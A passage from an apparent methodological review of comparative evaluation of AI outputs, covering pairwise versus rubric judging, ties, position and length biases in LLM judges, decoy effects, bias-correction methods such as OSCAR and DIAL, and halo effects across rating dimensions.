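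The response format can change the conclusion on the same subject. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) had 250 people rate artworks and another 102 choose between two at a time. The two experiments gave conflicting results, and a clear preference for human art appeared only when people chose between works. The researchers conclude that ratings may be too insensitive, although we can't tell from the conflict alone which format was right.

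A test is more informative when the correct answer is known. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 30 legal tasks and instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the documents. On some tasks, a lawyer scored each document with a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that earn or lose points. On others, the lawyer compared the documents in pairs. Lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

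However, the better documents were usually longer, so the lawyers may have been responding to length. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker document to reverse which document was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the comparison method's advantage over chance, or about 11 of the 16.9 points. This isn't necessarily a bias, since thorough legal work often needs more words.

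The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the test. The researchers varied qualities such as depth and nuance, but about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. A different rubric or a simple overall rating might do better. The study supports comparing outputs over scoring them with a rubric, but it used only pairs, so it doesn't show that picking the best of four works equally well.

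### Ties and forced choices

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or just said which of two was better, with "about the same" allowed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

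| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Preference, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Marking errors in each translation separately produced the fewest ties, but many of the wins were probably accidental. If two translations contain the same error and a translator notices it in only one, the other wins. For the Chinese-to-English pairs, translators marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% when they saw both. The researchers collected the separate judgments a year earlier than the others, which could account for some of the difference.

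All three methods ranked the systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs tested. In the tenth, the simple preferences reversed the order, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Song and colleagues estimate that collecting preferences alone costs about a third less than marking errors separately.

A forced choice would have turned the ties (16% to 19%) into wins, some of which might have reflected small but real differences. The *HelpSteer2* annotators had to name a winner unless neither response was valid. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, the annotators' combined verdict still favoured one in 45.5% of cases, so a tie between coarse ratings doesn't mean people see no difference. But in 22% of all tasks, the annotators' preferences averaged out to roughly zero, and each of those tasks would have counted as a win if only one annotator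 had judged it.

### Asking for the worst as well

Best–worst scaling asks judges to name both the best and the worst candidate in a block. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used it with four items at a time and the usual scoring rule:

score = percentage of times chosen as best − percentage of times chosen as worst

The paper cites earlier tests in which about 2N blocks of four items were enough to score N items reliably, with each item appearing in about eight blocks. Those tests involved ratings of language, and comparing AI systems may take more blocks because their outputs vary from prompt to prompt.

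Asking which candidate is worst, as well as which is best, can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the erratic system was best in 28% of five-way blocks and worst in 35%, so its score (best minus worst) is −7. Each steady system was best in 18% and worst in about 16%, for a score of about +2. The erratic system therefore ranks first when only best choices are counted, but last on this score.

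Subtracting "worst" votes from "best" votes doesn't remove position bias. Rodway and colleagues describe an experiment in which people shown rows of five pictures tended to choose the middle one when asked which they preferred, but not when asked which they liked least. A middle candidate would therefore gain extra "best" votes with no extra "worst" votes to offset them, so candidate order needs counterbalancing in this format too.

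## Experiments with AI judges on order and added options

An AI judge can compare the same outputs many times without remembering its earlier answers. Researchers can therefore change only the order, or add one more option, and see whether the verdict changes, which is much harder to do with people.

### Reversing the order of two outputs

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges this way in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four language models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and held each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, so that length would have little influence. Each judge saw all 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time. If a judge picked the same position both times, it had changed its verdict from one summary to the other.

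Between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt. Tossing a coin would flip 50%. The flips break down as follows:

| Judge | Article before summaries: first picked twice | Article before summaries: second picked twice | Article after summaries: first picked twice | Article after summaries: second picked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
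| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a judge's bias using someone else's study, because a different prompt layout may reverse the bias.

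Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, found that judges also differ greatly under a single prompt. They collected the comparisons in which swapping the order of two summaries changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 of these. In 794 it picked the summary shown second both times, and in one it picked the summary shown first both times. GPT-4o-mini had 329, with 273 for the second position and 27 for the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 for the second and 38 for the first. In the remaining cases the verdict changed in another way, such as a tie in one order only.

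### Separating position bias from inconsistency

A judge may flip its verdict when the outputs swap places because it favors one position or because it answers inconsistently. Inconsistency alone should make it pick the first position twice about as often as the second, so a clear gap between the two counts is evidence of position bias. GPT-OSS-120b had no clear gap when the article came last (11.3% against 12.3%), so inconsistency might explain its flips in that layout.

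To measure inconsistency directly, Zarei and colleagues repeated the same prompt three times for 50 of the articles, with the article placed last. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between identical calls but flipped 46% when the order changed, so almost all of its flips came from position. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% between identical calls and flipped 24% after a swap. Because a swap also involves calling the judge again, ordinary inconsistency could account for well over half of this judge's flips.

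Swapping the order also makes it possible to estimate both the quality gap and the position bias. In Zhang and colleagues' model, slightly simplified, output A's log-odds of beating output B are q + b when A comes first and q − b when it comes second, where q is the quality gap as measured by the judge and b is the judge's bias toward the first position. The average of the two log-odds is q, and half their difference is b. Suppose A wins 80% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second. The log-odds are then 1.39 and −0.41, so q is 0.49 and b is 0.90. Without position bias, A would win 62% of the time. If the two outputs were equally good, the judge would pick the first one 71% of the time. A reader who saw only the 80% could not tell how much of it came from position.

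A judge gives verdicts, not probabilities, so the researchers have to estimate b from many pairs and assume it is the same for all of them. Their estimates imply that, between two equally good summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would pick the first in 44% of decided verdicts, GPT-4o-mini in 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1%.

### Letting the judge call a tie

Zarei and colleagues found that letting the judge answer "equal" often didn't reduce disagreement between the two orders on its own, though it should help if position decides the close cases. They counted a disagreement whenever the two orders gave different answers, including "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. Disagreement rose in six of eight settings. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" in only one of 1,200 pairs, but its disagreement rose from 53% to 70% because merely mentioning the option changed which summary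 it picked.

The researchers got better results by having each judge first write an analysis of each summary, then compare the summaries on four dimensions, answering "equal" if it saw no difference. This cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same dimensions without the analysis or the tie option. However, the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases, and answered "equal" both times in 51% to 67%. Most of the new consistency thus came from judges declining to choose, and a win rate based on the remaining verdicts would describe a small and unusual part of the sample. The study also had no human judgments to compare the verdicts with, so their consistency doesn't show that they are right.

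### More than two candidates

A pair of candidates has two possible orders, so swapping them once covers both. A block of K candidates has K! orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), which is 6 for three candidates, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight. Testing every order is practical for three candidates but impractical for eight.

Rotation needs only K orders for K outputs. If a judge picks the same output in all four rotations of a block of four, position probably had little influence on that verdict. But rotation leaves 20 of the 24 possible orders untested, so the judge could still favour some systems if its verdict on an output depends on which one came just before. Balancing which outputs follow which, or drawing a different set of orders for each prompt, reduces this problem.

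An evaluator could instead run every pair in both orders, which takes 12 calls for four outputs. The verdicts could form a cycle like those in the translation contests. Zarei and colleagues checked 800 groups of three summaries of the same article. Judges named a consistent winner in all three pairs in only 15% to 46% of the groups, depending on the judge and layout. Among those groups, at most 1.7% had cycles.

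The experiments above asked which output was better, but the main evidence on long lists comes from tasks with one correct answer. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models between 5 and 160 options, for example possible diagnoses for a patient. As the list grew, the models chose options near the start more often. With 160 diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B took 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. The correct answers were spread evenly, so each figure should have been about 20%. The pattern persisted when the researchers numbered the options backwards, which rules out a simple preference for low numbers.

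Accuracy also fell with more options. Phi-4-mini went from 85% with five diagnoses to 9% with 160. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main reason, because adding irrelevant text to the medical prompts lowered the three models' accuracy by at most 8.5 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell much less, from 98.5% with five options to 77.5% with 160, but it dropped to 49.0% with 640.

Lin and colleagues shuffled the list several times, had the model pick a winner from each order, and then had it choose among those winners. With 160 options, this raised accuracy by about 20 points. Splitting the list into small groups and having the model choose among the group winners worked about as well, although a correct answer that loses in its group can't be chosen later.

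It isn't clear how much of this applies to blocks of three to eight generated outputs. The drift grew with the number of options, so it may be much weaker in small blocks. But good outputs are often similar in quality, and Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research that found stronger position bias in pairs of similar quality. *K-Sort Eval*, whose AI judge ranks five images at once, is closer to the usual best-of-several format, but its agreement with a human leaderboard doesn't show how much order affected the rankings.

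### Adding an option to the list

A verdict can depend on the other options in a block as well as on position. Rajput and colleagues tested whether the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added, as Luce's choice rule requires. They studied Jev, a commercial classifier that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis before the main run, and made 299,463 calls in total.

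For each of 2,500 texts, mostly customer requests, the researchers took the correct label and Jev's highest-rated wrong label. They asked Jev to choose between these two, then added a third label and asked again in all six orders. They repeated the calls to subtract the variation between identical runs. They analyzed shifts on the 647 texts for which both original labels had received at least 5%.

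In the two main sets of texts, adding one label typically shifted the odds by between 0.20 and 0.52 nats, which are units of the natural logarithm of the odds. A shift of 0.20 nats multiplies the odds by 1.22, which would turn an even choice into 55–45, and a shift of 0.52 nats multiplies them by 1.68, which would give 63–37. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, compared with differences of 0.15 to 0.17 nats between identical runs.

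These figures show the typical size of a shift regardless of its direction, and shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. Once direction is counted, the average shift for unrelated and randomly chosen labels was only 0.03 to 0.05 nats towards the correct answer. An irrelevant option can therefore affect individual verdicts but barely change a percentage based on hundreds of them.

A near-copy had a more systematic effect. When the third label was a paraphrase of the wrong one, the average probabilities fell between the predictions of Luce's rule and elimination by aspects:

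| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's choice rule | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev's answers | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label lost almost no probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. Almost all of the paraphrase's probability came from the wrong label, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the combined probability of the two, whereas a perfect substitute would have received half.

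The distortion also grew with the length of the list. With four options, two of them unrelated to the text's subject, the typical shift was 0.26 nats. It reached 0.68 with 32 options and 1.02 with 255, enough to multiply the odds by 2.8. Extra options from the same subject had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80 nats with 255 options.

Results from two other models suggest that reading the options together causes the shifts. Kev-4B scores each option separately, and adding one label moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. The odds of a version of Qwen that read the whole list in its prompt moved by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also stabilized its scores, but it then chose the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. An AI judge that reads four outputs in one prompt may have the same problem, although Rajput and colleagues didn't test one.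 The Jev results cover one version of the model, which sorts short texts into categories with a known answer.

### Worse options as decoys

Earlier hiring experiments come closer to a judgment of quality. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between job applicants with opposite strengths. For a nursing job, one applicant had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had six and three. They told the models that the two skills were equally important. They then added a third applicant with two and five years, who had less experience than the first applicant in both skills but more than the second in patient care.

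The researchers averaged the choices over all orders of the applicants. Adding the worse applicant, or decoy, made the first one more likely to be hired, which is known as the attraction effect. This happened in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4. GPT-4 also showed the effect in the remaining job once the researchers gave the decoy different qualifications. Explaining the effect in the prompt and warning against it made no significant difference overall.

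Rajput and colleagues found the opposite: adding a label similar to an existing one took probability from the existing one. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Rajput's added labels weren't worse versions of the existing ones. The hiring decoy was clearly worse on a numerical scale, like the decoys that work best on people.

When researchers enter a reduced version of their own method in the same block as the full version, the reduced version might take votes from the full one or make it look better by comparison. Running the comparison with and without the reduced version would show which happens.

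### Quality and a taste for presentation

Shuffling can balance positions because an output stays the same when it moves. Length and style are part of the output, so a judge's preference for a particular length or style is much harder to remove. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone can never separate quality from such a preference.

Suppose a wordy answer beats a terse one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Three explanations predict this same rate. The wordy answer may be one unit better, and the judge may have no preference for wordiness. The two answers may be equally good, and the judge's preference for wordiness may be worth one unit. Or the wordy answer may be one unit worse, and the preference may be worth two.

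Adding more answers doesn't help separate an answer's quality from the judge's taste for wordiness. In the standard model, a judge responds to θ + c × x, where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is wordy and 0 if it is terse, and c is the judge's taste for wordiness. Adding any amount to θ for every wordy answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves every predicted result unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing the assumed taste did not change how well the model could fit the data, even in the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The same algebra applies to first-choice votes under Luce's rule.

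Statistical corrections for length still produce an answer, but they get it by assuming that quality is unrelated to length. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen AI judges in a setting where that was true. They built answers from true and false statements and added wordy phrases without content to some of them. Each set had 30 answers, of which five were entirely correct, and the researchers counted how many of those five ended up in the judge's top five. The correction helped these judges most:

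| Judge | Correct answers in top five, uncorrected | Correct answers in top five, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |

Seven stronger judges found all five correct answers without help. Phi-4 gained six points, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about six, and the weakest judge found almost none with or without help. The gains were statistically significant for Llama and Qwen, which judged ten sets each. The other three judges in the table judged too few sets for a significance test.

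On real summaries whose length correlated with human ratings of quality, the same correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%, because it counted part of the summaries' quality as bias.

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. The first is to collect a few trusted verdicts, from people or a strong judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected scores match those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. With ten trusted verdicts, this method never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. However, the trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful corrections per set could be as high as 6%. The method also applied the correction in only 34% of the cases where it would have helped, or 59% with 40 trusted verdicts.

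The second is to write the same content in a terse and a wordy version and have the judge compare them. Because the two versions are equal in quality, any preference that remains after allowing for position must come from the wording. This works well for answers assembled from a fixed list of statements. It would be harder for a poster, where a plain and a polished version of the same content may differ in quality.

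A simpler option is to remove the length difference before judging. When Zarei and colleagues let the language models write summaries of any length, the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons. When they enforced the length limit, the longer one won 57%. But enforcing a limit changes what the comparison measures, because users will normally get outputs of whatever length the system produces.

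### What order corrections achieve and assume

Position bias is easier to correct, and two recent methods correct it while combining verdicts from many AI judges. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that averaging verdicts from the two orders shrinks the gap between systems, much as shuffling does, and makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is.

In the earlier example, output A won 80% of the time when first and 40% when second, which averages to 60%. Its estimated win rate without position bias was 62%. For closely matched outputs, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D², where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good outputs than the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time and the second 10% has a D of 0.8, so after averaging it shows only about 36% of the sensitivity it would show without position bias. Ranking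 judges by sensitivity would then put it near the bottom even if it could judge quality well.

OSCAR estimates each judge's sensitivity and position bias together, along with its preferences for long responses and for models from its own family. Liu and colleagues applied it to 65,208 existing verdicts in four datasets. Among 15 judges they could compare, the loss of sensitivity matched the formula closely. Including position also reduced prediction error on new prompts by 14% to 23%. In one dataset, this change moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matched the human ranking. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the dataset had only six systems and only the top two swapped places.

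OSCAR assumes that a judge's position bias adds the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison. Estimating a judge's other preferences requires stronger assumptions. If all the systems and judges come from two companies, a study can't tell whether a company's judges favour its own systems or those systems are better, so it needs a judge from a third company. OSCAR can estimate a preference for length because the same system writes longer responses to some prompts than to others. But if a system's longer responses are also its better ones, OSCAR will treat some of their quality as bias, much as Xu and colleagues warn.

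In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) also adjust the results towards human preferences. Their method first estimates each judge's position bias and its scores for the systems. It then identifies what the judges' scores have in common and uses a small number of human comparisons to set how much weight that consensus gets. To test it, they collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks, with the outputs shown in both orders.

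The researchers then unbalanced the data, so that only 5% of comparisons appeared in the swapped order, and added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. A simple pooled ranking became much worse, while DIAL's stayed stable. DIAL also needed few human votes. On a benchmark with 20 systems, its ranking agreed well with the human ranking with fewer than 800 votes, whereas ranking from that few human votes alone sometimes failed because the data didn't determine a finite score for every system.

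DIAL doesn't strictly need a judge to see every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A. Adding up the log-odds that the first output wins cancels the three quality gaps and leaves three times the position bias. This works only if the bias is constant across pairs. The saving in human votes also depends on human preferences resembling the pattern the AI judges share. When the resemblance is poor, DIAL can give human votes more weight, but it then needs more of them. It also treats people as all having the same preferences.

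Both methods handle only pairs. For larger blocks, one could multiply each output's strength in Luce's rule by a factor for its position, and estimate those factors by showing the same outputs in rotated orders. This would correct for order, but it would still assume that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged.

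## Whether verdicts on separate dimensions are separate evidence

Verdicts on different dimensions may not be separate evidence, even after correcting for order has made each one more reliable. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of four image generators, the TextDART version came first on both text accuracy and text aesthetics. The same ten people answered both questions about the same images. Someone who liked an image at first glance may have picked it both times, in which case the second win adds little evidence to the first.

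Suppose four equally good systems compete on four dimensions. If chance decided each dimension independently, the same system would come first on all four in one study out of 64. If every judge instead answered all four questions from a single impression of each block, the same system would come first on all four every time. Winning on all four dimensions is therefore stronger evidence than winning on one if the verdicts are independent, but no stronger if they all come from one impression.

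A system can also win on all four dimensions because it is better on each of them. The percentages would look the same, so telling these cases apart requires other evidence.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which people who rate someone on several traits let their general opinion of the person influence every rating. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* explains that a judge who likes someone tends to give high ratings for every favourable ability, so ratings of unrelated abilities become correlated. Thorndike found correlations of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64 in ratings of 137 aviation cadets, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

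A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because real abilities often go together. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the halo effect from real correlation. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, giving all five scores in one call. Depending on the judge, the average correlation between scores for different competencies was 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli then fitted a model of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, and correlated only the part of the scores that the model didn't explain. These correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.26.

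To compare AI judges with people, Sunkavalli had 11 of the models score two sets of English essays on the same traits as two trained human raters. The leftover correlations were:

| Essay set | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But the measure depends heavily on whose scores go into the model. When Sunkavalli left out the AI judges, the human raters' correlations were only 0.00 to 0.26, so Sunkavalli treats the comparison between people and AI judges as unresolved. Students wrote all of these essays, and the halo may be stronger for AI output, which is often fluent even when it is wrong.

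### How well dimensions predict the overall choice

If people judged every dimension from a single overall impression, their verdict on each one would predict their overall choice almost perfectly. Three studies that collected both dimension ratings and overall choices for the same outputs suggest that people do distinguish between dimensions to some extent.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, tested a system that answers a question by building a small interactive web page instead of writing a chat reply. Three annotators compared the two formats for each of 100 questions. They chose a winner or a tie on seven dimensions and then overall, and the majority decided each result. Against chat replies from GPT-4o, the results were:

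| Dimension | Web page wins | Chat wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic appeal | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Usability | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| Fit with the question | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Learnability | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Information clarity | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Task efficiency | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Overall | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The 26-point range shows that annotators didn't just give the same answer seven times. The overall figure is closest to the one for satisfaction, as expected, since that dimension is defined as the user's overall satisfaction and engagement. The overall figure is also 7 points above the average of the seven dimensions. About half of that gap comes from ties, because annotators gave almost no ties on the overall question. With each tie counted as half a win, the overall rate is 69.5% and the average of the dimensions is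 66.0%.

The web pages' appearance may have influenced other judgments in this study. Most annotators who commented on credibility preferred the web page, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that many users thought both formats answered the question reasonably well. They attribute the difference to presentation, such as clear layout and polished formatting. On every dimension, the web pages won between 81% and 89% of comparisons with chat replies from Claude 3.7. The pages might have been better in every way, or one strong impression might have decided the verdict on every dimension. Each annotator's answers would be needed to tell which, because two dimensions can have the same win rate even if the wins came on different questions.

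An older study collected the dimension ratings and the preferences from separate groups of people, so one person's halo couldn't link the two. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, evaluated six systems that summarise the findings of several medical studies. Two annotators with biomedical training checked each summary for fluency and compared its content with a human-written one. Five other raters compared summaries in pairs. The resulting ranks were:

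| System | Fluency | Population, treatment and outcome | Direction of effect | Strength of claim | Pairwise preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| BART (baseline) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

LED-base-16k was first or second on every dimension but only fourth in the pairwise comparisons. ITTC-2 came second in those comparisons although it was the worst at reporting the direction of effect (whether a treatment helped, harmed or made no difference), which is a serious failing in a medical summary.

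This result is more surprising because the pairwise question was which summary more accurately reflected the human-written one. Yet the preference ranking has a correlation of 0.71 with the fluency ranking and only 0.03 with the ranking for direction of effect. Fluent writing may have made summaries seem accurate. With only six systems, though, a correlation at least as strong as 0.71 would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The rankings for direction and strength of claim are identical, so at the system level those two dimensions provide only one result.

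The clearest sign that judges can keep dimensions apart comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, in which experts ranked three long AI-written reports at a time. An AI judge scored the same reports on four dimensions. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and counted how often the expert and the AI scores gave the same result, which could be a win for either report or a tie:

| AI score | Agreement with experts' overall preference |
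|---|---|
| Coverage of expected points | 47.3% |
| Citations that support their claims | 42.3% |
| Claims that their citations fully support | 41.9% |
| Relevant paragraphs | 34.5% |
| Average of the four scores | 51.6% |

Two experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time, so the average of the four scores did nearly as well as a second expert. It also did better than any single dimension. The researchers suggest that the four scores capture different parts of quality. They may, but averaging four noisy measures of the same quality would also improve agreement.

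A smaller test from the same study is more informative. Four experts judged reports on 20 questions in or near their fields, and this time they assessed each dimension before ranking the reports. The AI's coverage scores did not correlate with the experts' rankings (0.00) but did correlate with their verdicts on coverage (0.49). If a single impression had produced both the rankings and the coverage verdicts, the AI's scores should have matched them about equally well. The difference was smaller when five experts judged reports on 25 questions they had written themselves. There, the correlation was 0.09 with the rankings and 0.21 with the coverage verdicts.

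The experts also had different priorities. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own verdicts on relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. The medical raters differed in a similar way. A dimension can therefore matter a lot to some judges but still be a poor predictor of the group's overall choice.

### Three kinds of overall figure

Researchers can get an overall figure by asking a separate question about overall quality, pooling the votes from all dimensions, or calculating a weighted average. Readers need to know which method the researchers used, because the three can give different results.

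In a small example, every judge would give four systems these ratings out of 10:

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

D comes second on every dimension, so it gets no votes when judges pick the best system on each one. Pooling those votes gives A, B and C a third each. But if judges care equally about the three dimensions, they all pick D when asked for the best system overall. D also has the highest weighted average rating unless one dimension gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Weighting the first-choice shares wouldn't help D, because its share is zero on every dimension.

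The medical study came close to this pattern. ITTC-1 won the pairwise comparisons but was third on three of the four dimensions.

It can be hard to tell what an overall figure means, as the D2-Align study shows. Chen and colleagues report shares of 61.7% for detail, 52.2% for match with the prompt, 29.0% for colour and 48.2% overall. The setup description includes a separate overall question, which asked people which image they preferred considering all the other factors. But the analysis introduces the 48.2% as the result of "aggregating the votes", so it is unclear whether the figure comes from that question alone.

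The simplest reading is that 48.2% is D2-Align's win rate on the separate overall question, but neither the wording nor the arithmetic confirms this. If each question received the same number of votes, pooling the three dimensions would give 47.6%. Pooling all four questions would give 48.2% only if D2-Align had won about 49.9% on the overall question.

If the figure comes from a separate question, it shows how people balanced the three qualities, which can't be worked out from the other shares. If it comes from pooling, it adds no new evidence and depends on which dimensions the researchers chose. Giving colour half the weight and the other two a quarter each would lower it to 43.0%, while giving detail half the weight would raise it to 51.2%. Even a pooled figure above 50% wouldn't show that D2-Align would beat each rival, because it combines votes on different questions. A majority on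 a single question would show that.

### Getting more independent verdicts

The most direct way to reduce the halo effect is to ask about one dimension at a time. Sunkavalli found that having AI judges score each competency in a separate call halved the effect. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares ways to check AI outputs against a list of criteria, uses separate judgments for its main results. Judging five dimensions this way takes five calls instead of one.

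Lower correlations don't necessarily mean better verdicts, because separate calls could also lower them by adding random error to each score. Researchers should therefore check that the separate scores also agree better with trusted human verdicts on each dimension. A judge that answers one question at a time still reads the whole output each time, so polished formatting can influence all five scores.

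With human judges, researchers can put each question on its own screen. This stops people from copying an answer down a column, but they may still remember which output they liked. Assigning different judges to different dimensions keeps that memory from influencing later verdicts. If the verdicts then agree much less across dimensions, the halo effect is a likely reason for the earlier agreement, although differences in taste between people would also reduce agreement.

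Using separate judges adds little time when people can compare four images in seconds, but it adds much more when they have to read long texts. In the research-report study, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes in total, including the time to assess the dimensions. If most of the 45 to 50 minutes was spent reading, using four experts, one for the ranking and one for each of three assessment tasks, would take about two and a half times as much expert time, because each expert would have to read the reports.

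When one judge answers several questions, their order can also affect its answers. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) had six AI judges score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with all the criteria in one prompt. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest gap between a criterion's highest and lowest average scores across positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

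A shift that affects every system equally wouldn't change the winner, but the shifts aren't always uniform. Averaging over different question orders significantly improved the correlation with human scores in six of 12 cases, compared with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. The largest gain was from 0.20 to 0.29, for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so shuffling the questions for each prompt is a simple precaution.

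If the overall question comes last, as in the research-report study, judges may give the listed dimensions more weight than they otherwise would because they have just spent time on them. If it comes first, their overall choice may influence their answers about the dimensions. Researchers who need an overall preference unaffected by the dimension questions can ask one group only the overall question.

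Clear definitions help judges tell two questions apart, but they take work and may not be enough. The medical annotators agreed 90% of the time on the direction of effect in a generated summary, but only 36% of the time on whether its outcome matched that of the human-written summary. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues had already revised the instructions after two pilot rounds. Most disagreements were between neighbouring answers such as "agree" and "partially agree".

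In the research-report study, people and the AI judge agreed more about citations when both checked the same claims. When experts chose their own claims, agreement was between about 50% and 63%. In a later test with shared claims, it was 69% on whether a claim was fully supported and 75% on whether a citation supported its claim. That test also used different people and a simpler comparison, so the shared claims may not explain the whole improvement.

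Definitions should also keep dimensions from overlapping. Usability, learnability and task efficiency are different ideas, but a confusing page will probably do badly on all three. Listing them separately makes one weakness look like three. It also gives each system more chances to lead by luck, which a statistical test must allow for.

There is still a good case for asking each judge about all the dimensions at once. It costs less, and each judge studies the outputs only once. It also shows how the same person trades one quality against another, which is impossible if different people judge each dimension. Seeing all the questions together may also help judges keep the dimensions separate, since someone who knows that a question about beauty is coming has less reason to reward beauty under accuracy.

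One overall question is often enough to choose a winner, and a halo effect in the answers may not matter if users will form the same impression. Separate judgments are worth the extra work when a decision depends on particular dimensions, such as whether a medical summariser that people like also reports the right treatment effects.

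## How certain a percentage is

If researchers repeated one of these studies with new people and new prompts, they would get somewhat different percentages. The size of the difference depends mostly on what counts as one independent observation, and published error bars are often based on the wrong choice.

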